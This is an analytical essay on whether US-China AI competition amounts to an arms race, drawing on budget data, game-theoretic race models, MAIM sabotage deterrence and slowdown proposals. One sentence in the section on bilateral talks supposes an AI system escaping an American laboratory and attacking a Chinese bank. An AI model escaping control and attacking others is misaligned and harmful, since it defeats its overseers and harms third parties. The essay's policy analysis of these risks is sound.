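The United States and China clearly pass the first test. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists China first among the adversaries that justify the spending. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's military wants to match or surpass America's by mid-century and considers AI essential to doing so.

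Most AI development fails the second test. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that the leading companies work for profit and aren't building weapons. Diehl and Lambach's *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?* (2022) argues that AI is at most a component of weapons, and quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro's suggestion that "math race" would be a better name. It makes an exception for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator.

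But armies can use AI that companies built for other customers. Späth (2026) reports in *The Great AI Game* that the Pentagon's Maven targeting system used Anthropic's Claude to help planners select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026. In testing, a 20-person team with Maven had matched the speed of the 2,000-person team that chose targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Training Claude made American forces stronger, even though it wasn't an act of arming against anybody.

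The evidence is mixed on whether the United States and China are reacting to each other. Diehl and Lambach describe a plausible sequence of such reactions. Around 2014 the Pentagon began discussing a "Third Offset", a plan to preserve American military superiority through new technology. China followed with a national AI plan in 2017, which some Americans called a "Sputnik moment", and the Pentagon opened a joint AI centre in 2018.

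Recent American spending on drones also responds to wars that China isn't fighting in. When the Pentagon presented its latest budget, Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney pointed to drone combat in Ukraine. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told senators in May 2026 that one lesson the department took from the war with Iran was that it needed autonomous mine-hunting craft for the Strait of Hormuz.

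### Is military spending growing fast enough?

Michael Wallace quantified the fourth test in 1979. He thought military spending normally grows by 4 or 5 percent a year after inflation, but by more than 10 percent in an arms race, and sometimes by as much as 25. Both rivals' spending has to be growing abnormally fast at the same time, and each has to be responding to the other.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) applied Wallace's definition to AI and concluded that there was no arms race. He accepted that the United States and China were rivals of roughly comparable strength. But by one estimate, the Pentagon spent only $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. Scharre works at the Center for a New American Security, which Diehl and Lambach say did a lot to spread the phrase "AI arms race" in Washington.

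The Pentagon has since requested $53.6 billion for fiscal 2027 for autonomy, drones and keeping supply lines open under attack, four times the $13.4 billion it sought for autonomous systems a year earlier, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The budget of one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would have risen from $226 million to as much as $54.6 billion. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists a further $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. Together, the $53.6 billion and the $46 billion make up 6.6 percent of the Pentagon's $1.5 trillion request.

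These figures exaggerate the change, because much of the money isn't for AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*, $16.9 billion of the $53.6 billion would buy unmanned vehicles and only $4.5 billion would go to "collaborative autonomy". Even the whole $53.6 billion is less than Anthropic's annualised revenue, which passed $65 billion this summer.

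Congress also seems unlikely to provide most of it. The administration was counting on reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports that the White House budget director, Russell Vought, has acknowledged that this probably won't work, though he still hopes to find the money in other ways. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* offers $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, more than ten times its current budget.

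Percentage growth in spending on a new type of weapon is a poor test of an arms race, because that spending starts near zero. Wallace looked at total military spending. The Star's *The AI race* (2026) puts the American defence budget at about $850 billion in 2025 and $901 billion in 2026, and the Senate committee's bill would provide $1.07 trillion for 2027. That is growth of about 12 percent a year, or roughly 9 percent after inflation if prices rise by 3 percent a year. These totals don't cover exactly the same items, but American growth would be close to Wallace's threshold. The full request, which Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts at 42 percent above this year's budget, would have far exceeded it.

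China's announced military budget grew by about 7 percent in 2026, after three years of similar growth, according to torre.news' *China is betting on an AI-powered army*. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, objects that China doesn't declare all its military spending and that falling prices mean each yuan buys more. But undeclared spending raises the overall growth rate only if it grows faster than declared spending. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* cites independent estimates for 2025 of $335.5 billion and $341 billion, compared with an official figure of $246.5 billion. By those estimates, if declared spending grows by 7 percent, undeclared spending would have to grow by about 18 percent for the total to grow by 10 percent.

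By Wallace's standard, Scharre's conclusion still holds, mainly because China's growth has been steady. His evidence about the United States is weaker than it was in 2021.

Nobody has published a good current figure for China's spending on military AI. CSET estimated from 2020 contracts that China's military was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, and that 1.9 percent of its public contracts involved AI or autonomy. Those estimates don't measure growth since 2020. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of the military's requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. The military requested AI for command, intelligence and targeting, among other uses, but the requests don't show whether it has any of these systems.

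### When arming is cheap

An arms race in cheap weapons may also not show up in military spending. In December 2025 the Pentagon set out to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or less than $3,000 each. That total is about 0.1% of the Pentagon's budget for a single year.

AI for planning can be cheaper still. Späth reports that Maven's use peaked at about 20 billion tokens a day during the war with Iran. At $12 per million tokens, roughly what Anthropic charges for its mid-range models, that would cost $240,000 a day. Military contracts cost more, and the figure leaves out the sensors, staff and bombs. But private customers and investors have paid for most of the research, so an army can gain a lot of capability without much of the cost appearing in its budget.

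Gray's definition fits this competition better than Wallace's because it counts rapid improvement in arms as well as growth. By Gray's standard, the competition in autonomous weapons and AI targeting could already be an arms race. The clearest case of action and reaction is in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Jamming cut the radio links between drones and their pilots, and Ukraine responded with drones that can lock onto a target and strike it without a link. Huntington wouldn't have counted this as an arms race, because the two countries are at war.

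Scharre prefers to call military competition in AI a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less secure. The other may then arm too, and neither gains. He is most concerned about speed. If one army lets machines decide faster than people can, its opponent may feel compelled to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. Scharre compares this to the way predators and prey evolve to outrun each other, which biologists also call an arms race. Such a race doesn't require a large budget on either side.

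### A race with a decisive prize

*Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the strongest argument that AI is a race to be won. Aschenbrenner expected AI systems would soon do the work of AI researchers. Companies could then run millions of copies, which might make a decade of progress in a year. The resulting superintelligence could develop weapons far beyond anything a rival had. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, when American-led forces with a technological lead of a few decades destroyed a large Iraqi army while losing very few soldiers.

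In this account, a short lead can become very long. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its AI systems begin to speed up research tenfold. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made what would once have been five years of progress. The rival will then speed up too, so the leader has to use its advantage before then. If spies cut the lead to one month, the leader makes only ten months' progress in that time.

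Aschenbrenner understood how much this depends on secrecy. He thought security at American AI companies was terrible and feared that China would steal their key algorithms. He wanted the government to impose strict security on the laboratories and eventually take charge of building superintelligence. He also wanted the United States to lead by a year or two instead of a few months, partly so that it would have time to slow down and make its systems safe.

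Current evidence for Aschenbrenner's argument is mixed. AI does a growing share of the work at the leading companies, but Chinese models are only about six months behind, and secret methods have rarely stayed secret for long. A six-month lead might still be decisive if research suddenly accelerates as much as he expected, but it would matter much less if chip shortages slowed the acceleration.

American officials also talk about winning, though they seldom say what the winner would get. Lawfare quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins". Vice President JD Vance has warned that if the United States pauses over safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 stated winning as its goal but mostly discussed having the largest AI industry and setting the world's standards,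 which a country could do without a decisive breakthrough.

In his Senate testimony, Michael gave one of the few concrete figures for the American lead, six to 12 months, and said the United States might be able to extend it. He also complained that China was cheaply copying American models through distillation. If China can keep doing that, the competition will be hard to win outright.

### An innovation race

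In 2025 Stefka Schmid, Daniel Lambach, Carlo Diehl and Christian Reuter proposed the term "geopolitical innovation race" instead of "arms race". They meant a competition for technological leadership in which companies, universities and governments also work together across borders. They based this on 34 Chinese, American and EU strategy documents, in which they examined what each side hoped to gain, who took part, why they competed, and how they understood AI.

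*Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* (Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, 2025), a German summary of the study, reports that the United States, China and the EU all moved back and forth between treating AI as a contest with losers and as something that could benefit everyone. The United States emphasized leadership most, while the EU talked more about cooperation and regulation. Chinese documents described close coordination between ministries, provinces and leading companies. All three governments played down their dependence on foreign partners.

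The governments' motives were mixed. American documents linked economic growth to security, while Chinese ones combined the aims of global leadership, wider economic benefits and merging civilian and military technology. Status mattered too, since being good at AI marks a country as modern and powerful. All three governments mostly described AI as a key technology for the whole economy, though a few passages treated it as a weapon, including one in a Chinese paper that mentioned "killer bees". PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* adds that the governments had opportunities to cooperate across borders but rarely used them.

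The study has two weaknesses. The documents cited in the summary date from 2017 to 2021, before the main chip controls and ChatGPT. Governments also publish strategies partly to impress voters and investors, so the documents are better evidence of what governments want to be seen doing than of what they would give up for security.

Mixed motives don't rule out an arms race either. Germany built battleships before the First World War partly for prestige and partly to rally support at home, and historians still call the result an arms race. The study's stronger point is that most of the competition concerns a civilian technology that depends on foreign suppliers and researchers. Since 2021, the United States and China have both cut many of these foreign ties, so the competition looks more like a contest over security than it did in the documents.

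### A long contest of adoption

Jeffrey Ding thinks the country that uses AI most widely benefits most, whoever invents it. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the Bennett School at the University of Cambridge, also treats AI as a general-purpose technology. It suggests that people still talk about a race because a few American and Chinese companies are competing for a market in which one company's gain is largely another's loss, and observers assume that the countries are in the same position.

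A country in such a contest can do well with another country's model. When a French hospital uses Kimi K3 to write its reports, both the hospital and France benefit, even though China developed the model.

China's government has put a lot of effort into AI adoption. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. China's armed forces also treat adoption as their main problem. Wang and colleagues found that integrating AI into operations was central to the military's plans for what it calls "intelligentized" warfare.

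### How Chinese officials and scholars describe it

China's State Council also called AI a new focus of international competition in its 2017 plan, which set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to Diehl and Lambach, people in China's military often mention an AI arms race. Some Chinese scholars have written about a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. Scharre has a very similar worry.

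In diplomacy, China's leaders usually reject the idea of a race. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and he proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation. Xi Jinping made a similar appeal at the conference a year later.

These statements also serve China's interests. A country that can't buy the best chips has reason to argue that nobody should monopolise AI, just as American officials who want money for drones have reason to say that speed wins. Budgets and purchases are better evidence of what both governments intend. FDD notes that China's government also promised to invest more in AI in the 2026 document that announced its higher military budget.

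### More than one contest

Some researchers doubt that there is a single race. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), an anthology from Cambridge, collects essays by diplomats, economists, technologists and others who reject the idea of a zero-sum contest between two superpowers. *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races* (2025), a journal forum, proposes that AI intensifies several existing rivalries, including those over nuclear weapons, cyber operations and air power. A country could be ahead in one of these rivalries and behind in another.

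Späth, at the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, argues that the United States and China are in a different contest from other countries. For those two, the best models, the most compute and the best researchers help decide who dominates. In his view, other countries can't win that contest and don't need to, because open models catch up with the frontier within months. They need to choose whom they depend on and on what terms.

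These two claims are consistent only if a lead of a few months matters a great deal between the United States and China. If open models bring everyone close to the frontier, China benefits just as Austria does, unless the United States can do something decisive while it is ahead. Späth expects the outcome to depend on whether companies can stop others from copying their models.

Other countries may not settle for managing their dependence. Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, reports that more of them are developing their own AI capabilities, along with chokepoints they could use against others. It thinks the field may become more fragmented as a result, with several centres of power and governments increasingly treating AI as a security matter.

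### What each description assumes

The table sets out what each description assumes about excludability, and what evidence would count against it.

| Description | What countries compete for | Can the leader exclude its rivals? | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race with a decisive prize | Superiority that rivals can't reverse | Yes, at least until it has used its lead | Rivals match every advance before it changes the balance of power |
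| Innovation race | Wealth, security and status | Partly and for a time | Governments consistently sacrifice trade and growth for military advantage |
| Adoption contest | Productivity and effective armed forces | It doesn't need to | An inventor pulls far ahead before AI has spread through its economy |
| Several contests | Different things in each | More in chips than in models | The country with the best model soon leads in everything else |
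| Arms race | Military advantage over a particular rival | Either way | Forces grow slowly, or without regard to the rival |

An arms race doesn't depend on excludability, because rivals can compete whether or not they have the same weapons. Once Germany could build ships like HMS Dreadnought, Britain and Germany competed over how many they had. The Soviet Union's first atomic bomb closely followed the American design, and the two countries went on to build tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. If the United States had kept the bomb to itself, the Soviet Union would probably have built up other weapons. So neither keeping AI from China nor sharing it would by itself prevent an arms race.

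The evidence so far best fits an innovation race that includes something like an arms race in autonomous weapons. Whether the race has a decisive prize is harder to judge, because the main evidence would be an acceleration in research that hasn't fully happened. A government can reasonably prepare for that possibility without assuming that each new chatbot brings it closer.

### Does calling it a race do harm?

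In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of talking about a race, having one, and somebody winning it. They argued that the talk alone can make governments feel insecure and discourage them from cooperating. It may also start a real race, in which companies and armies take less care over safety. They suggested describing AI as a shared project with benefits for everyone.

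Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that there was little evidence that China's government was racing to build superintelligence, and that Americans who opposed regulation had found the idea useful. Lawfare gives the example of Senator Ted Cruz, who said when he announced a hearing on AI in May 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden American developers with rules. Politicians do use the race as an argument against regulation, but they might have voted against regulation anyway.

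The Bennett School essay is more about the risk to countries outside the contest. If Britain or Vietnam thinks of AI as an arms race, it may spend its energy on choosing a side when it should be finding out which foreign suppliers it can't do without.

The usual reply is that states respond to what their rivals can do, whatever anyone calls the competition. A Chinese general who sees the Pentagon order 340,000 drones will want drones, or defences against them, even if American officials call the purchase innovation policy. The order of events partly supports this reply. Diehl and Lambach date the popularity of the arms-race story to about 2016, two years after the Pentagon started planning its Third Offset. In 2020, after several years of talk about a race, AI was still less than 1 percent of American military spending, which suggests that the talk had little effect on budgets.

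But the reply works better for battleships than for AI. As Scharre notes, nobody can count AI systems the way they count ships or missiles, so governments must rely more on what their rivals claim. During the late 1950s, Soviet boasts helped persuade many Americans that they had fallen behind in long-range missiles. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States still later deployed more than 1,000 missiles. Domestic politics and the armed services' demands kept the build-up going after its original reason had disappeared.

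Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show how good the models inside it are. If a company publishes a model's weights, foreign governments can test the model. For secret military systems, they have to depend on spies, glimpses of the systems in combat, and what the other side's officials say.

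## Does keeping AI from rivals make a race more dangerous?

A country that keeps AI from a rival can stay further ahead, which gives it more time to make its own systems safe. But the rival may respond by rushing, hiding its work or using force. Several mathematical models of such races help show when each outcome is likely. Nobody has tested the models on states, so their results follow from certain assumptions and don't predict how Washington and Beijing will behave.

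### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum µ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

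A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety in equilibrium is

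s = lead / e

up to a maximum of 1, where the lead is the gap in capability between the top two teams.

Suppose the leader's capability is 1.2, the follower's is 0.8 and enmity is 0.8. The lead is 0.4, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and there is a 50 percent chance of disaster.

The leader isn't more careful because the follower would then race. Suppose the leader chose a safety level of 0.7. The follower could win with a level just under 0.3, for a payoff of nearly 0.3, but would get only 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 by letting the leader win. If the leader chooses 0.5, the follower has to cut its safety level to below 0.1 to win, for a payoff of slightly less than 0.1. Letting the leader win gives it 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so it has no reason to race.

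If the lead grows to 0.6, the leader's safety rises to 0.75 and the chance of disaster falls to 25 percent. If the lead stays at 0.4 but enmity falls to 0.4, the leader can choose complete safety.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

The result also depends on what the teams know. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the model gives these risks:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
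|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if the other is weak too, which doesn't happen often. When each team also knows the other's capability, the leader cuts corners whenever its rival is close, even if both are strong.

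For example, suppose the teams' capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8. If the leader knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.95, which leaves a 5 percent risk. If it also knows the follower's, it chooses 0.1, and the risk is 90 percent. But if the capabilities are 1 and 0, knowing the follower's capability reassures the leader, and the risk falls from 50 percent to zero.

More competitors usually make a race more dangerous. When every team's capability is known, the average risk rises from 42 percent with two teams to 67 percent with five, because some team is more likely to be close behind the leader. This supports keeping AI from other countries if doing so keeps them out of the race altogether.

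### Adding luck

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker state win by luck. If the two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the probability that state 1 wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here m is the race's decisiveness, or how much a small difference in performance affects who wins. A state that is 0.2 ahead in performance wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1 and 88 percent of the time if m is 10.

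More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to pay off. Once luck is included, knowing both sides' capabilities becomes safer than knowing only one's own, unless the race is very decisive. In one example with high enmity, this reverses when m, the measure of decisiveness, is about 6. At that level, a state that is 0.2 ahead would win about 77 percent of the time.

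Emery-Xu and his co-authors expect decisiveness to be low in a new field and to rise as researchers learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what to build, and the United States prioritized speed over safety.

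They also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Both sides then take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This kind of race seems closer to AI development than one in which only the winner's precautions matter, since companies release dozens of systems along the way.

Some historical cases fit the model loosely. During the American missile build-up after the Soviet boasts of the 1950s, the United States thought it was far behind but couldn't see its rival's forces. The space race illustrates the danger of a close, public contest. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States hurried its own satellite programme. A launch failed in December, and another succeeded the next month. But Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases can't confirm it, and nobody measured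 the enmity between the two sides on a scale from 0 to 1.

### The frustrated follower

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets the race continue over many rounds. Each side gradually learns more about a technology, and the follower may catch up. In every round, a state can use the most powerful version it can build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, so a disaster is still worse than losing.

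In this model, a wider gap isn't always safer. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the follower will certainly lose if it waits, and enmity is 0.8, so waiting is worth −0.8. If it uses a risky system now, it has a 30 percent chance of winning, a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 50 percent chance of losing anyway. The gamble is worth

0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.6

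so the follower takes it. If enmity is only 0.3, the gamble is worth −0.35 and waiting −0.3, so it waits. It also waits if enmity is 0.8 but its chance of winning is only 2 percent, because the gamble is then worth about −0.82.

A follower that is hopelessly behind tends to give up. A follower that has caught up can be more careful, because it can get the same performance from a technology it understands better. The danger comes from a follower that is behind, badly wants to win and still has a reasonable chance. The leader may rush as well, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster.

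Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology somewhat safer can raise the overall risk, because states that would have waited decide to use it. This complicates the case for sharing safety methods, which Bostrom considered one of the more clearly beneficial kinds of openness. Making the technology safer does lower the overall risk if both sides would use it anyway.

### When a longer lead buys safety

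None of these models includes export controls, but controls can change both the lead and enmity. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, safety is the lead divided by enmity, so controls make the race safer only if they increase the lead by a larger percentage than they increase enmity. For example, suppose chip controls increase the lead from 0.4 to 0.5 and enmity from 0.6 to 0.9. The leader is then further ahead, but its safety falls from 0.67 to 0.56.

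Keeping AI from a rival can raise enmity without making anyone angrier, because enmity also reflects how much losing would hurt, as Emery-Xu and colleagues point out. Losing a race by a month is bearable for China if it expects to have a model as good as America's within six months, but much worse if it expects the United States to keep the technology to itself permanently.

A longer lead over China also gives an American company little extra time for safety work if its closest competitor is American. Suppose OpenAI is one month ahead of Anthropic and six months ahead of Moonshot. If chip controls put Moonshot a year behind, OpenAI still can't spend more than a month on extra safety work without losing first place. To use the longer lead over China for safety work, the American companies would have to slow down together, through an agreement or because the government made them.

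The leader must also want to use its lead to improve safety. In the models, it does so whenever it can without losing the race, but a real leader could instead use the time to earn more money or get even further ahead. A leading company does sometimes use the time for safety. Anthropic, for example, gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software.

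The Manhattan Project is a less encouraging example. The United States was far ahead of Germany, but its lead added little safety because it didn't know it was ahead. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

The project didn't slow down much when the Americans learned the truth, either. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some worry remained until the first test, in July 1945. Germany had surrendered more than two months earlier, but the United States now wanted to use the bomb against Japan. A government that builds something to stay ahead of one rival can easily find another reason to hurry.

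### When exclusion makes the follower desperate

If Stafford and colleagues are right, China could be the dangerous kind of follower. It is roughly half a year behind, close enough to have a chance. Chip controls that put it a year behind might make it more willing to gamble without making it give up. Full access to chips might let it catch up and be more careful, and much stricter controls might leave it too far behind to compete.

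This matters only if Beijing cares enough about winning, which is uncertain. As Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has argued, there is little evidence that it is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. There is also little evidence that the controls have made Chinese companies careless. Some have removed dangerous cyber skills from their latest models, even though a shortage of chips gives them a reason to skip such work.

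The evidence that exclusion encourages rivals to hide what they have is much stronger. The controls gave Chinese companies a reason to smuggle chips and to rent them through intermediaries, and both practices make it harder for Americans to judge how much computing power China has. In a very decisive race, not knowing a rival's strength could make both sides more careful. In a less decisive one, it could lead Washington to think China is closer than it is and rush for no reason.

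Exclusion can also lead to war. After the United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, Japan had to choose between giving up its conquests and seizing oil elsewhere before its reserves ran out. It attacked Pearl Harbor in December, partly to stop the American fleet from interfering when it seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. But Japan was already fighting a large war in China, and the embargo was a response to its occupation of southern Indochina that July. China's military also depends less on the latest Nvidia chips than Japan's did on oil, since it can operate without the chips.

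An attack on Taiwan wouldn't solve China's chip shortage, because TSMC's factories depend on foreign machines, parts and engineers and would probably stop working without them. But export controls weaken one reason for China not to attack. If China already can't buy TSMC's best chips, it loses less if a war destroys the factories that make them.

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe in which a state's decision to attack a rival depends more on how soon the rival is likely to finish a weapon than on whether it is developing one. If the same is true of AI, a permanent gap in ordinary chatbots is unlikely to start a war, but a belief that the United States will have superintelligence within a year and share it with nobody is much more dangerous.

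Keeping AI from a rival is therefore most likely to make a race safer if it leaves the rival too far behind to gain by rushing, if the leader knows how far ahead it is and uses the time to work on safety, and if the rival can accept losing. It is most likely to make the race more dangerous if the rival is only months behind, expects the gap to become permanent, and has some way to strike before then.

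### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), tries to deal with this last danger. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They want to keep advanced chips and the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, who might use AI to make a virus or attack a power grid. They also want states to use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces.

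"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes deterrence between rivals such as the United States and China. If either tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, the other would sabotage the attempt with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) that is supposed to have kept the nuclear powers from attacking one another. Under MAIM, a state threatens to act before its rival has finished building superintelligence, rather than to retaliate after an attack as under MAD.

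Washington and Beijing both have reason to keep a model that can design viruses away from terrorists, so they could cooperate on that. But under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), neither could safely try to win the race outright by denying AI to the other, because the other would sabotage the attempt before it succeeded. MAIM therefore fits chip controls that preserve a modest lead better than controls meant to make the lead permanent.

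Sabotage is physically possible. Clancy and Naugle mention that Iran has already targeted data centres with drones. Attacking a nuclear power's data centre would be far riskier, and the Iranian case doesn't show that threatening such an attack would deter anyone.

### Can a state see what it has to stop?

The most common objection is that deterrence requires each side to know what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress because a new algorithm might matter more. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials even though they were watching China closely. Progress might also happen too quickly for spies to notice, or happen in many laboratories at once.

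A state might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might overlook a real bid until it was too late. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also argues that great powers are unlikely to identify the critical threshold before a rival reaches it.

The higher the stakes, the less evidence a state needs before it attacks. Suppose a state would lose 20 units by sabotaging a rival, including the risk of retaliation, and 100 if the rival became dominant. Sabotage is worthwhile if the state thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that the rival is about to succeed. If the loss from the rival's dominance were 1,000, the threshold would fall to 2 percent, and no intelligence agency can reliably tell a 1 percent chance from a 3 percent one.

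Each side also knows the other is making this calculation. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which a state attacks because it expects to be attacked. Spying could make the spiral worse, because an agent who enters a laboratory to check its progress can also steal its methods, and the victim can't tell which the agent came to do.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that it is unclear which activities would justify sabotage, and that sabotage might not work. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours an international halt to developing superintelligence.) Destroying a data centre delays a project, but the state running it may have copies of the weights elsewhere and can build or rent more computing power. If sabotage would delay the project by only a few months, a determined state may accept the risk of being sabotaged.

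Chip controls also complicate threats against data centres. A large data centre in Inner Mongolia is fairly easy to find and to threaten. If the controls lead a Chinese company to spread its training over rented chips in Malaysia and Brazil, the United States would have to attack neutral countries to stop it by force. But Washington might be able to get the companies that own those chips to switch them off, which is far less dangerous than a missile strike.

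Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anybody endorsed the idea, because no superpower would let a rival gain a permanent advantage. The right precautions could turn these threats into a more stable form of deterrence. The original proposal includes several, such as improving communication, verifying what data centres are doing, and building them far from cities.

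MIRI accepts that states can't be expected to do nothing, and this part of the argument is persuasive. Defenders of MAIM can also say that a state could demand an explanation, then demand inspections, and then damage some software before resorting to missiles, which would leave time to correct a mistake. If training a superintelligence takes millions of chips, an attempt would be hard to hide completely.

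These replies make a stronger case for the precautions than for the threat of sabotage. Inspections and a hotline would reduce the risk of a mistaken attack even if no state made that threat. The threat might still deter a reckless bid for dominance, but it works best if progress is slow and visible. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry about superintelligence partly because it might develop quickly and out of rivals' sight.

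### Slowing down together

If neither a long lead nor the threat of sabotage reliably makes a race safe, the competitors could agree to slow down. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call and promised to do the same.

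Both companies promised the step that slows them down the least. This is roughly what one would expect from the models, since a company that slows down alone loses its place to a competitor. Coordinating the pace would solve that problem within the United States, but Chinese companies could use the time to catch up.

Amodei has long supported chip controls, and they fit his proposal well. If Chinese companies are a year behind instead of six months, American companies can slow down for longer before they lose the lead. But the same lead could make an agreement less attractive to Beijing, which would be promising to stay behind. An agreement that offered China something in return, such as some chips or a share of the benefits, would be easier for Beijing to accept, but it would mean withholding less from China.

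The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for such a bargain. Under it, most countries gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that sharing technology could likewise persuade states that are far behind not to race. China is much closer to the United States in AI than most of those countries were to having a bomb, so it would probably ask for more.

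The US government may not share American companies' willingness to slow down. Two weeks after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. A government that takes this view won't use the time gained from chip controls as the lead-time argument requires.

### Have the controls prevented talks?

The day before Trump made that remark, his administration announced results of his summit with Xi Jinping. Axios reports that the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and to begin a dialogue, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls the China–US AI dialogue. The next exchange was due by November.

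The channel could help most with false alarms. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese bank, a quick explanation might keep Beijing from treating the attack as deliberate. But as announced, neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what either country may build, so they don't remove the pressure to race.

Chip controls haven't made talks impossible. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, 19 months after the controls began. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. When China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024, it blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, not the chip controls.

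The controls may even have given Washington something to bargain with, as in the truce of October 2025. But the truce helped settle a trade dispute that both governments' restrictions had made worse, and it produced no limits on AI. The later delay in adding DeepSeek and other companies to the Entity List suggests that a government may stop enforcing its controls to keep talks calm.

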